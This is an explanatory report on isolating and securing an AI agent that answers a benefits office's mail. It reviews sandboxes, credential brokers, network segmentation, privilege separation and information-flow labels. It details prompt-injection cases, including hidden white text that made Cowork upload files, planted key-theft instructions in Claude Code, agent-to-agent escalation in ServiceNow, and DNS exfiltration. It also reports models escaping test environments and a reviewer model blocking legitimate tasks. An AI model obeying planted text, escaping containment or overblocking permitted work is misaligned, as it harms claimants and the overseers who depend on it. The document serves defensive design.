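Stronger isolation also matters more as models get better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how several OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment in July 2026. The benefits agent's normal work doesn't involve hacking, but an attacker who takes over the agent could instruct it to hack.

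A less obvious drawback of virtual machines is that they can hide an agent's activity from security monitoring software. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, first ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, customers' security teams asked why they couldn't monitor activity inside it. They couldn't because the isolation that contained Claude also kept their monitoring software out. Administrators can now collect event logs afterwards, but these don't allow live monitoring. The benefits office should therefore record the agent's activity outside the virtual machine.

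### Keys the agent never holds

A sandbox doesn't protect anything the office puts inside it from a hijacked program running in the same sandbox. In Maiti's fleet, one agent's start-up file contained 12 keys, the secret strings that let a program use outside services. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that every program on its machine could read. A hijacked PDF converter on that machine could have copied those credentials without escaping a sandbox, and a stolen key usually works from any computer until someone cancels it.

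A credential broker keeps keys away from the agent by holding them outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without a key. The broker checks the destination, attaches the right key and forwards the request, then returns the answer. Maiti runs a broker beside each agent, and the broker also limits how often the agent may call a service and how much data it may send.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a stricter version for coding agents. Some programs won't start without a key, so the agent gets a meaningless placeholder. The broker replaces it with the real key only in one specified part of a request, and only for the exact services the key belongs to. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the broker can read, the broker blocks the request. It also removes the real key from replies, since a service might send it back in an error message.

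In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee ordinary-looking instructions to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One step was to read the employee's cloud keys from a file and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that the model's safeguards look for departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. With a broker, the file would have contained no keys, and a block on unapproved destinations would have stopped the transmission.

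An attacker can still send requests through the broker while they control the agent. The broker at the benefits office should therefore hold only a token limited to the current case. A program hidden in a claimant's payslip could then look up that claimant's record, but it couldn't steal the token or use it to access anyone else's.

### Separate memory, caches and search indexes

Starting a new virtual machine for each letter achieves little if the agent carries notes, and any instructions planted in them, from one letter to the next. The office should store notes under the claimant's number and load only those for the current case, so that planted instructions stay in the file of the claimant whose letter contained them.

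Search indexes are easier to overlook. Software that lets an agent search documents by meaning usually copies their text into a separate index. The database's row-level rules don't cover this copy unless someone rebuilds them there. If the office put every claimant's letters into one index, a search about housing payments could return a stranger's letter, including her private details and any instructions an attacker had planted. EchoLeak's email reached Copilot through this kind of search. The index needs to filter by claimant number before it returns anything to the model.

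A cache saves money by storing an answer and reusing it when the same question comes up. If two claimants ask "Why did my payment fall in March?" and the cache compares only the questions, the second claimant receives an explanation based on the first one's earnings. The office has then disclosed a record without any attack. To prevent this, the cache must store the claimant number with each answer and check that it matches too.

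A supplier that serves several councils from one system has to keep each council's memory, index and keys apart, preferably in separate stores, so that one missing filter can't expose data about another council's residents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that the documents and keys an agent collects are an attractive target for attackers.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) measures the overhead of thorough separation between apps. In one of its examples, which involves no attacker, a user books a doctor's appointment through a health app, mentioning recent heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma, and then asks a travel app for a flight to Paris. The travel app's description includes a request for any personal information already on record. When the two apps shared a memory, the model sent the travel app the user's medical history along with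 the flight booking.

IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's request and uses a separate model to choose the app. Apps can't contact each other directly. Ordinary software carries their messages through the hub in fixed formats, and the user must approve any sharing of data, either each time or with a standing permission.

Wu and colleagues compared it with an otherwise similar system without isolation, using GPT-4 for both. The two did equally well on tasks that used apps, but the isolated system took longer:

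| Kind of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with isolation |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

Isolation added less than 30% to the time taken for about three quarters of requests. In a sample of the requests, it made the system 1.85 times as expensive to run. Most of the delay came from extra planning by the models and from retrieving stored data. The prototype also started every app's environment from nothing, which a working system could avoid.

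Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the system without isolation. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% triggered a permission request, always with a warning. Those attacks would still need the user's approval to succeed, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. In an office where the agent works unattended, the software should refuse such requests.

Wu and colleagues leave out attacks that stay within one app. If a malicious email takes over the email app, IsolateGPT stops it from reaching the user's cloud files but not from misusing the user's email. The benefits agent reads letters, opens records and sends replies all in one program, so it would gain little from this design unless the office split those jobs into separate programs.

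### The benefits office's network

Virtual machines and brokers depend on the network around them. At the benefits office, a single gateway can combine the credential broker, the policy gate and the outbound allow-list, which names the only addresses a system may send data to. The agent's virtual machine connects only to the gateway.

| Component | May contact | Refused links |
|---|---|---|
| Mail intake | The gateway, to deliver one letter and its claimant number | The agent's virtual machine, the record system |
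| Agent's virtual machine | The gateway | The record system, the model provider, the mail server, other virtual machines, the internet |
| Gateway | The token server, the record system, the model provider, the mail server and the log store | Payroll and everything else |
| Record system | Nothing; it only answers lookups from the gateway | Any connection it would have to start |
| Mail server | Outside mail systems, to deliver replies to the address on file | Messages that come straight from the agent |
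| Log store | Nothing; it only accepts new entries from the gateway | Changes or deletions by the agent |

Firewalls enforce these limits by dividing the network into segments and blocking any traffic between them that isn't on the list. In the HSE's flat network, one infected workstation could try to connect to almost anything. In this design, a program that escaped from the agent's virtual machine would still be in a segment whose only exit is the gateway. The log store is separate because an attacker who controls the agent would want to erase the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise against giving agents write access to logs.

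The domain name system (DNS) is one route that often stays open by accident. Before a program connects to a website, it requests the site's numerical address from DNS, and the request goes to a server that the site's owner controls. A program can therefore send out data by putting the data in the site name it looks up. Ghosh reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described a research agent that had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the agent's network filter didn't cover. Ghosh's virtual machines have no network card and can't make DNS requests. Their only link is a direct channel to the host, which looks up the names for them.

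The other route is an address inside many cloud services where programs running there can get credentials. Ghosh's system blocks this address even if the allow-list includes it. In Maiti's fleet, the security audit agents are allowed to contact it and every other agent's machine, so a hijacked audit agent would be especially dangerous.

Allow-lists of IP addresses are also awkward to maintain because large services change their addresses often. Allow-lists of site names rely on the name the program gives, and Anthropic warns that a program can sometimes name an approved site while its encrypted connection leads to another one. The benefits office can avoid most of these problems because its agent needs so few services. The agent asks the gateway for "model", "lookup" or "send", and the gateway supplies the address.

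The network's actual configuration also has to match the planned one. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems from test environments that should have been offline but had been connected to the internet by a configuration error. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal the error, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it now tells testers to verify the configuration before each evaluation. The benefits office can check its own configuration by trying every connection that should be blocked from inside the agent's virtual machine.

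### When the sandbox holds and the data still leaves

Even a network configured as planned has to let some data out. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use a permitted route to steal files from it.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, then gives it a Word file found online that is presented as instructions for the task. The file also contains text hidden in white one-point type on a white background. When the user asks for an analysis of the folder, Claude follows the hidden text. It uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file storage service, using a key the attacker included in the text. The uploaded file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asks the user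 for approval.

Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to almost every outside address. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Anthropic's own address was on the allow-list. Cowork needs that address to reach the model. The software that checked outgoing traffic let the upload through because its destination was approved. Anthropic later wrote that the sandbox had worked perfectly, yet the data was exfiltrated.

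PromptArmor mainly used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in another test it got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records this way. Anthropic lists the attack among the risks it missed. PromptArmor says the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the same weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic now treats each entry on an allow-list as permission to use everything the service at that address can do. It fixed the flaw by adding a check inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic also observes that the widely used virtual machine and sandbox software held up, but the traffic filter it had written itself failed. The benefits office's gateway would be the newest and least tested part of its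 system, so the office should build it from established products where it can and keep its own code short.

The office can apply the same lesson to each of its permitted routes:

- **The model provider.** The gateway attaches the office's own key, rejects any request that already contains one, and allows only requests for text. The agent has no need to upload files.
- **The clerks' screens.** To close the route that EchoLeak used, the screen should show drafts as plain text, with no pictures or working links.
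- **The mail server.** The agent supplies only the words of the reply, and the gateway fills in the address on file, so the office's own mail server can't carry records to an attacker's address.

None of these rules checks the meaning of what the agent sends. Ghosh says his system controls whom an agent may talk to but not what it says to them.

### A vendor's model or the office's own

The connection to the model provider is the hardest one to restrict, because the model has to read the letter and the record to write a reply. How much data an outside company sees depends on which parts of the system it runs.

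A vendor can run both the agent and the sandbox, as Anthropic does in a managed service where the customer sends requests and receives results. This suits an office without the staff to maintain virtual machines, but the office then depends on the vendor to isolate the agent and, as with ShadowLeak, on the vendor's logs to detect a theft.

The office can instead run the agent itself and use the vendor only for the model. The agent still needs an outbound connection to the model service, as Anthropic notes in its instructions for hosting agents. Maiti's agents ran on Google's cloud and used Claude through Amazon's, so anything they sent to the model passed through a second company's systems.

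Case-bound tokens don't limit how much data accumulates at the provider. If a provider kept each request for 30 days, it would hold about 22 working days of the office's mail, or 66,000 letters with the matching records. A breach at the provider could expose all of them, even though the agent never had access to more than one record at a time. Before sending any real letters, the office should find out how long the provider keeps requests, who can read them and whether the provider trains models on them. A contract that forbids storage would prevent most of this accumulation, if the provider keeps to it.

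Running a model inside the office's own network keeps the text away from the provider and lets the office close that outbound link. But the office then has to buy and secure the servers, and it can use only models whose developers let customers run them. These models may resist planted instructions less well than the best commercial models, so the office should compare them before it decides. Every claimant's text also passes through one model server, so the server's caches and logs need the same separation as the agent's.

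Local hosting doesn't stop prompt injection, because the model still reads the stranger's letter along with the office's instructions. The paragraph planted in the letter could take over the model whether it runs on the office's own servers or in a vendor's data centre, and the model would then misuse the office's database and mail server.

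## Separating the part that reads outsiders' text from the part that acts

The privilege rule that David C relays would prevent this misuse by lowering the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. He credits the rule to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

A model that reads a letter from an unknown sender should have no tools, because an unknown person is allowed only to write to the office. Even a token that opens one record for ten minutes gives the model too much access. If the model also reads a landlord's statement, it may do only what the landlord and the unknown sender are both allowed to do.

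An agent that followed this rule could read the letter but couldn't look anything up to answer it. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Developers can get around this by dividing the agent, so that the part that reads outsiders' text has no privileges and the part with privileges never reads that text.

The benefits office has a reason to separate the two parts even if it already uses case-bound tokens and replies only to the address on file. Suppose a fraudster writes in a claimant's name and includes an instruction for the agent to tell her to call a certain number and confirm her bank details. The agent complies with both restrictions because it opens only her record and emails only her, but she receives the fraudster's message from a genuine government address.

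### Willison's two models

The best-known way to divide an agent comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It has three components:

- The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outsiders' text.
- The quarantined model reads outsiders' text and has no tools. The designer assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment.
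- The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and passes results between the models.

The controller stores outsiders' text under variable names, and the privileged model sees only the names. If a caseworker asks for a summary of the latest letter on a case, it works like this:

1. The controller passes the caseworker's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest letter under the name `$VAR1`.
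3. The controller fetches the letter and stores it under that name.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller gives the letter's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
6. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the caseworker.

A planted paragraph can distort the summary, but it never reaches the model that has the tools. It could still mislead the caseworker, for instance into copying data onto an outside website.

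As the one exception, Willison lets the quarantined model send the privileged model a category if the controller first confirms that it is on a fixed list. The privileged model must see only a variable name in place of any other output, even output that has passed through several models, because a hijacked model can copy the attack into whatever it writes.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake can undo the protection by letting outsiders' text reach the privileged model. Google DeepMind later found a flaw in the design and built a more elaborate system, CaMeL, to address it. Google also says the two-model design partly inspired a safeguard in Chrome, in which a separate model checks the actions that the main model chooses. But unlike the privileged model in Willison's design, Chrome's main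 model reads web pages, so an attacker can still influence it directly.

Willison's design works well when a trusted caseworker states the task. It's harder to use for mail processed without a caseworker, because the task is in the letter. A privileged model that receives only `$VAR1` in place of the letter's text can't distinguish a question about a payment from a request to change an address.

### Six patterns for limiting outside text

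Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) include the two-model design among the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

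| Pattern | What it forbids | What it still permits | A suitable public-service task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Any action outside a fixed list, and any feedback from actions to the model | Matching a request to a ready-made action | Directing website visitors to the right form |
| Plan, then execute | Changes to the list of tool calls after the model reads outside text | Tasks whose steps are known in advance | Emailing tomorrow's appointments to a caseworker |
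| Map-reduce | Any influence of one document on how a model reads another | Sorting and counting many documents | Finding all the letters that mention an eviction |
| Two models | Outside text in the model that has the tools | Storing, moving and displaying text | Summarising a letter for a caseworker |
| Code, then execute | Changes to a program that the model wrote before reading outside text | Longer jobs with repeated or conditional steps | Rebooking patients after a clinic closes for a day |
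| Context minimisation | The user's original words in the model's input when it writes the answer | Answering questions from a trusted source | Explaining the rules for a benefit |

The plan-then-execute pattern protects the steps better than their contents. If someone asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, a planted calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can change what the email says. The code-then-execute pattern has the same weakness.

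In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Software or another model then combines the answers. When an employer screens job applications this way, hidden text in one CV can raise that candidate's score but can't lower anyone else's.

How well context minimisation protects an agent depends on how much the designer removes. One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' ten case studies is a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, gets a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. If the designer removes only the patient's original message before the explanation step, the summary remains and might repeat an instruction planted in the message. The designer can remove the summary too, or replace it with a form that has no free-text fields.

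### A form between two models

The benefits office can combine some of these patterns to answer its mail:

1. A reading model receives the letter and nothing else. It fills in a form with one of nine themes, a month, and whether the matter is urgent.
2. Ordinary software checks that every entry is on its list, then uses the case-bound token to fetch the parts of the record that the theme requires.
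3. A writing model receives the form and those parts of the record, but not the letter, and drafts the reply.
4. The gateway sends the reply to the address on file.

For the claimant who asked about her housing payment, the form would contain "payment change, March, not urgent". The writing model could then use her record to explain that her reported earnings rose in February. The fraudster's phone number couldn't get into a reply through the form, because the form has no field for it. The software must also keep the record's notes field from the writing model, because that field can contain outsiders' text.

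This form allows only 9 × 12 × 2 = 216 different messages, so the office can check what each one would cause, which would be impossible with free text.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of restriction on three agents. The quarantined model could pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The researchers also limited the length of lists of these values, since an attacker might otherwise use a long one to spell out an instruction.

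The shopping agent received each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10. The calendar agent received meeting times chosen from preset slots, and the bug-fixing agent received a type of bug and the numbers of suspicious files and lines.

| Agent | Tasks completed without and with the restriction | Attack success rate without and with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% and 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
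| Calendar | 90.0% and 91.0% | 63.0% and 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% and 45.0% | 98.9% and 0% |

The attacks were simple, but a more sophisticated one would have had no more room for an instruction. How much performance the agents lost depended on the task. Meeting times fit into a list, but bug reports contain explanations that a few numbers can't replace, and the bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks. The benefits office would see the same difference between a question about one payment and a letter about a bereavement, a debt and a dispute with a landlord. It could add "other" to the list of themes and send letters in that category to clerks.

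A free-text field, such as a box for "further details", would undo much of this protection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes research in which structured fields passed between agents had enough room for instructions in ordinary language.

### 649 attacks on a divided email agent

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) separately measured the effects of splitting an agent in two and of structuring the messages passed between the two parts. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents. They gave one agent the emails and a single tool, which stored a summary. The other agent could send email but saw only the summary. In the structured version, the summary had separate fields for the sender, subject, main content and action items, though some of these fields still held free text.

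The attacks came from a public competition with 461,640 entries. Cheng and Tsao filtered out failures and duplicates, which left 22,899 texts. They tried them all on a single undefended agent running gpt-5-mini and kept the 649 that succeeded.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no defence | 649 | 100%, because of the selection |
| Single agent, structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
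| Two agents, unstructured summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

The undefended agent had resisted about 97% of the 22,899 texts, so it was much less vulnerable than a 100% attack success rate would mean. But using only the 649 attacks that succeeded is a useful way to test whether division helps when a model's own resistance has failed. Division blocked 647 of them, far more than the structured summary did in a single agent.

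The experiment doesn't show how the divided agent would handle the other 22,250 texts. Some that failed against the single agent might succeed against the divided one, perhaps because the reading agent rewrites a poorly worded instruction as a clear action item. Cheng and Tsao estimate that 0.009% of the whole set would succeed against the divided agent, but this assumes that all the untested attacks would fail.

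Testing only texts that had already succeeded also exaggerates the improvement. Because a model's output varies between runs, some of the 649 texts would probably have failed in a second run against the same undefended agent. Cheng and Tsao didn't try adaptive attacks either, and a small risk of success could still produce zero successes in 649 attempts.

In the full arrangement, 63.7% of summaries still contained injected content. A checker looked for email addresses, tool-call fragments and known attack phrases, but it let everything through so that Cheng and Tsao could measure the leakage. The platform guaranteed that the reading agent couldn't send email, but not that the sending agent would ignore injected content that reached it, so the 0% result depended partly on how the sending agent's model behaved.

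### How much information may cross

A strict form is safe but can leave out facts that the acting model needs. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) instead allows a short hint in free text. Its Explore Agent reads the outside text and follows the Safe Agent's progress. When the Safe Agent lacks a fact for its next step, the Explore Agent sends a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. A detector checks the hint for planted instructions before the Safe Agent sees it.

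The design relies on an observation that successful attacks on the newest models tend to be long. In a test on software bugs, a 100-character limit kept the agent useful:

| Arrangement | Bugs fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One undefended agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents with no communication | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues also varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints made the agent more useful but easier to attack. With limits of 50 and 100 characters, the system cost about twice as much to run as a single agent.

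They then designed an adaptive attack, using a model to write short malicious hints and planting text in the bug reports that told the Explore Agent to copy a hint verbatim. In single-step tests, the agent did so every time. In full runs, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

When they reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded. The same could easily have happened with some of the 649 OpenClaw attacks. This should give the benefits office little reassurance, though, because an attacker who fails by chance can send the same letter again.

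One of the successful hints was only a statement that a file wouldn't load because a certain string was missing from the end. It contained no command, but the Safe Agent eventually added the string.

A length limit is therefore a poor fit for claimants' letters, where a harmful message can be short and ordinary. "She has moved to 12 Mill Lane. Please send all future letters there." is only 68 characters long, and no detector could tell from that text whether she had moved. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. The office would do better to use a form wherever one can record the necessary facts.

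### How a compromise spreads between agents

A large public service may have dozens of agents that give each other work, and each hand-off can spread an attack. Suppose one agent reads a planted instruction and repeats it in a message to a second agent. If the second agent trusts the message, it follows the instruction using its own permissions, which may be greater than the first agent's. The attacker can do this without access to the connection between the two agents.

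AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated this in Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's widely used software for managing support requests. AppOmni's researcher used an account that could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. He created a ticket with instructions for an agent to copy the description from a confidential ticket into his own, and to find other agents to help if necessary.

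An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent recruited a second agent that could read and change records, which copied the confidential text to where the researcher could see it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. The agents followed text from someone with far fewer privileges than the administrator but acted with the administrator's privileges, which the privilege rule forbids.

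ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and clarified the risks in its documentation, according to The Hacker News (2025). By default, the software had put the agents in one team and let them find each other. AppOmni mainly advises putting agents in separate teams for separate tasks and having a person supervise powerful tools. It sells a product that monitors such agents, but following this advice doesn't require buying it.

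In 2026 Pillar Security found a related weakness in Google's public code repository for its Agent Development Kit. Only highly privileged users could directly trigger some of the agents there. Attackers could still manipulate the agents to gain more privileges, access credentials and tamper with proposed code changes, according to the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026). Google deleted the vulnerable workflows.

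An attack can spread between agents even if they don't exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated users who each had their own assistant and passed around documents that the assistants read and edited. An attack spread to many of the assistants through the documents and the assistants' own memories. A case file sent from a benefits office to a housing office and then to a hospital could spread an attack in the same way.

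Some designers add a second model to review what an agent proposes. This helps only if the part that acts doesn't rely on the reviewer's approval alone. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) replaced the reviewer in a four-agent system with a program that forged approvals. With no further checks, the system carried out every unsafe action in the test. When ordinary software checked each action against an independent policy, the system carried out none of them, even though every approval was still forged.

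Signed approvals weren't enough in this test because the attacker had the signing key and could produce valid signatures. The study covered only 60 tasks and one model. It also assumed the reviewer was already compromised, so it measures the value of the independent policy, not how easily an attacker could fool a reviewing model.

In a separate test, Safin and colleagues planted a fake approval in a document. The reviewing model let no unsafe actions through, but it became so cautious that it blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. An attack on the benefits office could similarly delay honest claimants even if it exposed no records.

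Fixed-format messages make it much harder for an attack to spread between agents. An attacker can't use a form that carries only a theme, a month and an urgency mark to instruct the next agent to recruit a more powerful one. The receiving software should still apply its own rules about what each message permits, as it would for a message from an unknown sender.

### False values in permitted fields

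A form can also contain false information. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop an attacker from making the quarantined model pass on misleading information.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message, but an attacker had added text with a different ID to that message. CaMeL followed its planned steps exactly, yet gave the wrong person access because of the false ID.

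Suppose the benefits office adds a monthly earnings field to its form. A claimant's payslip shows £400, but hidden text makes the reading model enter £4,000. The number is in the right format and within the permitted range, so the software accepts it. If the office acts on it automatically, her housing payment may stop, even though no instruction has reached the writing model and nobody has opened a record without permission.

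Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can often achieve as much with an ordinary false document. A claimant who wants to understate her earnings could forge a payslip without knowing anything about language models. But a clerk can see the false figure on a forged payslip, while a clerk who opens this one sees £400 and may never look for the hidden text. The claimant may not have put that text there, since someone else could have prepared the document or sent it in her name.

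The office should therefore record the figure as reported in a document, not as an established fact, and keep an image of the page with it. Before the office stops or reduces a payment, a clerk should check the figure against the image and use the contact details already on file to ask the claimant to confirm the change.

Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent used the median score from all of a product's reviews, so one false review usually made little difference. The benefits office may have only one payslip for March, so it needs to compare the figure with a source the sender can't change, such as the earnings the employer reported to the tax authority.

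## Tracking where data came from and checking each action

A note that the £4,000 came from a payslip protects the claimant only if it stays with the figure. If the note is lost when software uses the figure to calculate a new payment and a model puts the result in a letter, nobody reading the letter can tell that the payment is based on an unchecked document. Information-flow control keeps the note attached. The system labels each piece of data on entry, carries the labels through every computation, and checks them before data leaves or an action takes effect. Computer scientists developed this method for ordinary programs in the 1970s, and several research groups have recently adapted it to agents.

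### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels:

- an integrity label, which records who could have influenced the value and in the simplest scheme is either "trusted" or "untrusted";
- a reader set, which lists everyone who may see the value.

When software or a model computes something from several inputs, the result takes the lowest integrity among them. Only people who may read every input may read the result. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and a result *z*:

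integrity(*z*) = min(integrity(*x*₁), …, integrity(*x*ₙ))

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ)

Untrusted ranks below trusted, and ∩ keeps only the people in every set. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may receive a summary of both.

The policy gate then makes two checks, neither of which depends on recognising an attack. The action's integrity must be high enough for that kind of action, and every recipient must be in the reader set of whatever the action sends out.

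Some designs let an outgoing message through if it passes either check. A caseworker could then tell the agent to send a file to a tribunal outside the file's reader set, because the office trusts the caseworker. The same instruction in a stranger's letter would fail both checks, so the agent couldn't send the file.

An integrity label can also list everyone who could have written any part of a value, and a result computed from several values gets their combined list. The office could then let a signed-in claimant change her own phone number only if the request's list has no one on it but her and the office. This is close to the rule David C relays, that a model should have no more privileges than the people whose text it is processing.

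*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the integrity rule to a model that K. J. Biba published in 1977 to protect data from improper changes. In the paper's version, a program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. An agent that opens a stranger's letter therefore drops to the letter's level and can no longer change a payment. It can regain the higher level only if someone trusted vouches for what it has read, a step known as endorsement.

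### One letter with its labels

Suppose someone writes a letter in the name of claimant 4471, asking why her housing payment fell in March and requesting a reply to a new email address. The office has fixed the steps in advance: open the letter, look up the record, draft a reply and send it.

| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The office's fixed steps | Trusted | Anyone |
| The letter | Untrusted | Claimant 4471 and caseworkers |
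| The address given in the letter | Untrusted | Claimant 4471 and caseworkers |
| Her payment record, without the notes field | Trusted | Claimant 4471 and caseworkers |
| The address on file | Trusted | Claimant 4471 and caseworkers |
| The draft reply | Untrusted, because the letter went into it | Claimant 4471 and caseworkers |

The office's email rule allows untrusted text in the body of a message, since otherwise the agent could never answer a question. But the decision to send and the recipient must both be trusted, and the recipient must be permitted to read the draft.

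If the agent tries to send the email to the address given in the letter, the gate blocks it, because a stranger could have chosen that address and nothing shows that it belongs to anyone in the reader set. The gate allows an email to the address on file. The decision to send is trusted because the fixed steps call for a reply whatever the letter contains. If one model had read the letter and then decided whether to reply, the decision would be untrusted and the gate would block every reply.

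Reader sets also prevent a leak that a fixed reply address allows. Suppose the agent still has its broad service account, and the claimant herself plants a paragraph asking it to send four other people's records to her own approved address. Each record may go only to its own claimant and the caseworkers. Only the caseworkers may read both her record and the other four, so the gate won't send a draft based on all five to any claimant.

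Labels must last as long as the data does, or an agent in a later session will treat a summary saved in the notes field as the office's own words. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command line for agents that stores labels with each file, so the file's restrictions still apply to commands in a new conversation. Labels can also be lost when one agent gives another a task in ordinary language. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes sending data separately from the instruction so that the data keeps its labels.

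A draft can pass both checks and still do harm. It could include a fraudster's request that the claimant call a certain number and confirm her bank details, because the email rule allows untrusted text in the body and she is a permitted reader. The false £4,000 could reach her in the same way. But the gate will stop that figure from changing her payment if the office lists payment changes among the actions that need trusted inputs.

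### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds labels to Willison's two-model design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the flaw this fixes. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, but if an attacker has planted text there, it may extract the attacker's address instead. The attacker then gets the document, even though the privileged model never sees the planted text and the assistant takes exactly the steps it planned.

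Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL handles a request:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For every value, it records where the value came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs a fact from an outside text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model without tools and stores the answer as a labelled value.
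4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Bob's address came from notes that an outsider might have altered, so the policy can block the email or have the assistant ask the user first.

Willison also points out a privacy benefit. The planning model has to be capable, but it doesn't see the documents, so a vendor could run it while a smaller model on the user's own machine reads the private text. The benefits office gets the same kinds of letters every day, so the planning model could write one program for each kind, a programmer could check it, and the office could reuse it without calling the model again.

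According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to prevent succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points on AgentDojo is modest, but requests in that benchmark usually state the whole task, which suits a system that plans everything in advance. Stanley and colleagues cite a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require unexpected steps. An office would have the same difficulty if it wanted an agent to sort out a complicated case over several exchanges.

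### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, the system in Costa and colleagues' paper, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. After each tool call, software compares the labels on the result with those on the text the model has already seen. It shows the model any part that wouldn't lower the integrity of that text, and stores the rest under a variable name, showing the model only the name.

The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES can therefore adapt its plan to what it finds, but it loses access to sensitive actions once it opens the variable.

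Costa and colleagues also propose labels that record how much information an answer can contain. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email where it would block free text. The benefits office could use these labels for the form that its reading model fills in for its writing model. The tests of FIDES didn't include this feature.

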